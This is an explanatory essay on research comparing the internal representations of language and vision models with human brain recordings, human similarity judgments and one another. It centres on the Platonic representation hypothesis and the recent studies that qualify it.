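If brain scores reflected only length and position, lowering a model's score should do the model little harm. Merlin and Toneva tested a version of this idea in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (March 2026). They further trained three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model) to keep predicting words well while making their representations as useless as possible for predicting fMRI recordings of people reading the same text. Control models had the same training, but with the scans in scrambled order, so they no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed in how well they predicted the brain recordings.

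On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other. Merlin and Toneva also ran the experiment in reverse, training models to predict the brain better. These models beat the controls in every setting, but the original models, without further training, outperformed them in some.

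Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is important for linguistic competence. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that models and brains share information that is useful for language. Real scans carry information about the text, so training a model to stop predicting them removes some of that information from the model. Scrambled scans carry much less, so the training removed less from the control models. A model that lost information about word meanings would do worse on language tests even if it processed sentences in a completely different way from the brain. The result therefore fits well with the view that the match comes largely from word meanings.

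Most of these experiments used small or old models, so they reveal little about the strongest models of 2026.

### Which is the odd one out?

Judgments of similarity are easier to interpret than brain recordings and bear more directly on concepts. In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one that is least like the other two. Each object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk might go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which is more like milk than tomato is.

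The largest collection of odd-one-out judgments uses THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, so even an ideal predictor could match only about 68 per cent of their choices, compared with a third for random guessing.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it a written description of each object and saved the representation from which it produced the object's name. For each set of three objects, they found the two with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's choice.

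| Method | Human choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 |
| Fixed word vectors | 43.5 |
| Vectors for word senses | 49.7 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.4 |
| Ceiling | 67.7 |

LLaMA3-70B closed a little over half of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. Vectors for word senses, a much simpler method, had already closed nearly half. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, partly because it had only text while people saw pictures.

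The model did better on broad categories. When Xu and colleagues assigned each object to the category with the most similar average representation, such as animals or food, the result matched the human category 91 per cent of the time. They also used the representations to place objects on 52 scales, such as animals by speed, and the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. A language model can therefore learn much about how people classify objects without having seen any, but its finer similarity structure only partly matches that of humans.

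Vision models can be given the same pictures as people, but their match with human similarity judgments is also limited. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared more than 75 vision models and found that the match depended strongly on training data and task, and very little on the network's design or size. Researchers have since developed ways to adjust vision models after training so that they match people's judgments better, for example in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues' *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025).

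Scores that depend on such adjustments can be misleading. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted linear maps from the representations of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments. It then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments and fitted all 20 models to these. Sometimes the best fit was not the model that had generated the judgments. Brain scores use the same kind of linear map, so the model with the highest brain score may not be the one most like the brain.

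### Representations and answers can disagree

A model's answers don't always match the similarities in its own representations. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 small and mid-sized language models on 2,539 sets of three words, in which people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. At their best layers, several models' representations matched the majority's choice about 82 per cent of the time, as often as the average person did. But when the researchers asked the models directly, some of the smallest did no better than guessing. One Qwen model scored 80 per cent by its representations and 44 per cent by its answers. For the largest models tested, the two scores were about equal.

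Even the representations differed from people's judgments in some consistent ways. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", while every model that had learned only to predict text favoured "rat". The models' representations were also poor at predicting which questions people would disagree about.

Further training to follow instructions, which most chatbots receive, tends to make models' representations more like people's. In Linhardt and colleagues' experiment, it raised one Qwen model's score from 66 to 80 per cent, though other models gained little. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 models' answers about 128 of the THINGS objects with data from 12,340 people. Instruction training was among the strongest predictors of a close match, while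 the number of internal settings mattered little. Some of the likeness may therefore come from teaching models to respond as people want, which would make the likeness weaker evidence that the world itself favours human concepts.

Similarity judgments about objects are a fairly easy test, because people mostly agree about what a lion or a banjo is. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied sarcasm, jokes, idioms and slang. They had 211 students and four language models rate 240 sentences, such as "This food is gas", on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. To measure agreement, they correlated people's ratings with the models' ratings. They also used RSA to compare which sentences were similar for people and for models, counting two sentences as similar if they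 had similar ratings across all 40 questions. Each model did the task twice, with slightly different instructions.

| Model | Ratings, first run | Similarity structure, first run | Ratings, second run | Similarity structure, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

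In every case except Llama's first run, the models' ratings agreed with people's more closely than the similarity structure did. Idioms and slang were among the weakest categories. Larger Gemma models did not do consistently better.

Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar answers may come from different underlying representations. That may be true, but they calculated the similarity structure from the models' ratings and did not examine the models' internal states. They also averaged the ratings for all the sentences in a category before comparing models with people, which hides errors on single sentences. They compared the similarity structure sentence by sentence, so those errors count in full. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if a model organised figurative language just as people do but rated individual sentences a little erratically.

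## Comparing AI models with one another: the Platonic representation hypothesis

If the structure of the world leads systems to represent it in certain ways, models with different designs and training should come to resemble both people and one another. Resemblance between models is easier to test than resemblance to people, because researchers can read a model's internal state exactly, which they cannot do with a brain.

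Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such convergence is already under way. Their hypothesis is that as models grow larger and more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things on a wall. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and good enough models recover the things that cast them. This hypothesis is about a model's whole similarity structure, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about separate concepts, such as "tree".

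### Why models might converge

Every task a model has to perform rules out some representations. A model that only has to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones could represent them in many ways, but few of those would also let it name the objects and judge how far away they are. Larger models should also be more alike. If a best representation exists, a large model is more likely to get close to it, while two small models may approximate it differently. A large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

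They also prove that convergence would happen in a simplified world. This world is a series of events, each with exactly one picture and exactly one description. One model sees the pictures and another reads the descriptions, and each learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. With enough data, the best representation f makes the similarity between observations a and b equal to:

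f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that each occurs, and c is a constant. The similarity is high when two things occur together more often than they would by chance. Pictures of lightning and rain occur together as often as descriptions of them do, so both models learn the same similarities.

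Real pictures and texts don't contain exactly the same information. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption always leaves out some of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed, which suggests that missing information reduces their agreement.

### The test on 1,024 captioned images

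For their main test, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the results with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items that model A places closest to it, and N_B(i) the k items that model B places closest. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

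score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3. If a photograph of a cat has a dog, a fox and a sofa as its neighbours in the vision model, and its caption has the dog, the fox and a glass of milk in the language model, that item scores 2/3.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. If two models were unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one model would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the chance level is about 0.01.

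The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. This is sixteen times the chance level, but it means that even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues chose this score after early attempts with a more common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), showed only a very weak trend. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, so it reflects the overall structure of a representation. The researchers thought this was too strict, since the exact distance between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

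### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why size alone can make large models look alike.

One is width, the length of the list of numbers that makes up a representation. If the lists are long and there are only 1,024 items to compare, even two sets of random numbers will have a CKA well above zero, because they can line up by accident in so many ways. Width hardly affects the neighbour score, whose chance level depends only on k and the number of items.

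The other is depth. A model processes its input in successive layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond. Researchers therefore compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models allow 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores usually exceeds the highest of 144.

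To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images no longer went with their own text, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search over layers. Doing this many times shows what scores models of a given size can reach when there is nothing to agree on. If t is a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is:

(observed score − t) / (1 − t)

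Anything below t counts as zero. An observed CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, would become 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since models with the same overall structure would also have the same neighbours.

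*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a reason why neighbours could match when distances don't. Suppose every model encodes the same attributes of an object, such as being furry or having four legs, but weights them differently. Objects that share many attributes will then be close together in every model, while the exact distances will depend on the weights.

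The correction itself may partly explain the weaker trend in CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of CKA rises with the number of directions in which a representation spreads out. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, and in larger models the threshold can rise faster than the score. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the correction no longer reversed the trend. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

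*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure overall structure without using distances. It joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After the correction, this overlap still generally rose with capability, and agreement about distances was again much weaker. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour score.

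### Millions of images

Whether two items are neighbours depends on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 assorted images, the ten closest to a sports car might include a bus, because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the comparison set to as many as 15 million captioned images, and the neighbour score between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

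That is still far above the chance level, which is now below one in a million. But identical representations would agree however large the collection was. Two vision models, or two language models, kept much of their agreement in the larger sets, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The fall in agreement between vision and language models therefore reflects a real difference in how they arrange things. In a large collection, a vision model might place a car next to others photographed from the same angle, while a language model might place it next to others of the same make.

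When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, the score hardly changed. They therefore regard the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found as coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, which is close enough to group a car with other vehicles but not with cars of the same make. Ten out of 15 million is a proportion about 15,000 times smaller. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. The two accounts are compatible because the models differ at the finer scale.

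Koepke and colleagues examined what the models share using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. When they averaged the images in each class and compared only the classes, vision and language models had an RSA correlation of 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 for every pair of vision models. When they compared individual images, the agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between vision models. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap.

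One result fits less well with the view that fine structure differs. The ordering of images within a class should be the finest structure of all, yet agreement on it between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models. The fall in the neighbour score is better evidence for that view.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. On benchmarks of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the models have kept improving, but their agreement with DINOv2 has levelled off. The trend partly continues on benchmarks closer to the models' original task of predicting text. Comparing every language model with the same vision model might itself limit the agreement, although larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result.

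Some shared structure remains after both re-examinations. A model trained only on text and one trained only on images still sort the world into similar broad categories. Similarly, in the previous section, a language model matched human categories well but only partly matched people's finer similarity judgments.

### Similarity before any learning

Agreement between two language models is harder to interpret, because much of it can exist before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions.

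| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour score (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both measures. Width could inflate the CKA figures, but not the neighbour scores, which have a chance level of about 0.006. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' shared design, and say training then makes the models less alike. Untrained networks also get surprisingly high brain scores.

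The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems. If the models were alike because they had a better grasp of reality, they should have been most alike on the problems they got right.

None of this easily explains the agreement between vision and language models, which receive different inputs. That remains the more interesting result.

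### Shared data made by people

Models that converge on broad categories may be converging on the structure of the world, or only on how people record it. People wrote the text and captions, took most of the photographs, and chose what to photograph and from what angle. A picture of a birthday cake and a sentence about one share a subject, but they also both come from a culture in which people photograph and write about birthday cakes.

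Experiments on small models support the idea that shared data matters. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of models on datasets that overlapped by a controlled amount. In nearly every case, the more examples two models shared, the more similar their representations were. To test the effect of tasks separately, they gave both models the same images of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels, so that one model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. Similarity rose as the labels overlapped more, and sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect. Large language models have much of both in common, since many learn to predict text from Wikipedia and the same web scrapes.

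Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, agree more about common words than rare ones. This fits either explanation, because more examples improve the models' estimates whether they are estimating the world or how people write about it.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could make those systems' representations human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

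A philosophical objection applies even if the data had no human bias. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that agreement between models doesn't establish what their internal states represent. Suppose a state occurs when a model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". A second model with the same pattern would agree with the first in either case. The paper suggests deciding between these interpretations by studying how the rest of the model uses the state. Without such evidence, convergence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

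A model that learned human categories from human writing still has those categories, so its likeness to humans is real even if it comes from shared data. But when models share data, their agreement is weak evidence that the categories reflect the structure of the world. A model trained on very different data, such as a robot's sensor readings, might not share them. Models can also converge without becoming more like people. The relabelling experiment showed that image classifiers can agree because they rely on the same faint patterns, which people don't use.

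Colour is a more direct test. Huh and colleagues measured how often different colours occur near one another in small photographs, and separately took language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception. Language can't explain the result from the photographs, but that result may still reflect human vision, because cameras are designed to suit human eyes.

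### Whether the same factors make models more like brains

If larger and more broadly trained models are approaching a representation of reality, and the human brain has one too, then the factors that make models converge should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies to see whether this is true of three factors: model size and capability, the range of training tasks, and the number of modalities (kinds of data, such as text, images and sound).

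Larger and more capable models generally predicted brain activity better. But when Lin, Zhu and Schuler compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Larger models have longer lists of numbers, which give the linear map behind a brain score more variables for predicting brain activity. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions.

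The evidence on tasks is also mixed. In a study of 25 models, training them to follow many kinds of instruction improved the match by 6 per cent on average, but another study found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

Support for the hypothesis was most consistent in comparisons of modalities. Models trained on both images and text, or on both video and sound, usually predicted brain activity better than models trained on one alone, including in language areas. The hypothesis predicts this result, but there is a simpler explanation, at least when people are watching films in the scanner. A model that receives both the pictures and the sound has more information about what the person is experiencing.

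López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally but not uniformly support the hypothesis. Their review provides only modest support for it, because they judged each study qualitatively and did not pool the results. In addition, 22 of the 25 studies relied on brain scores, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with shared concepts.
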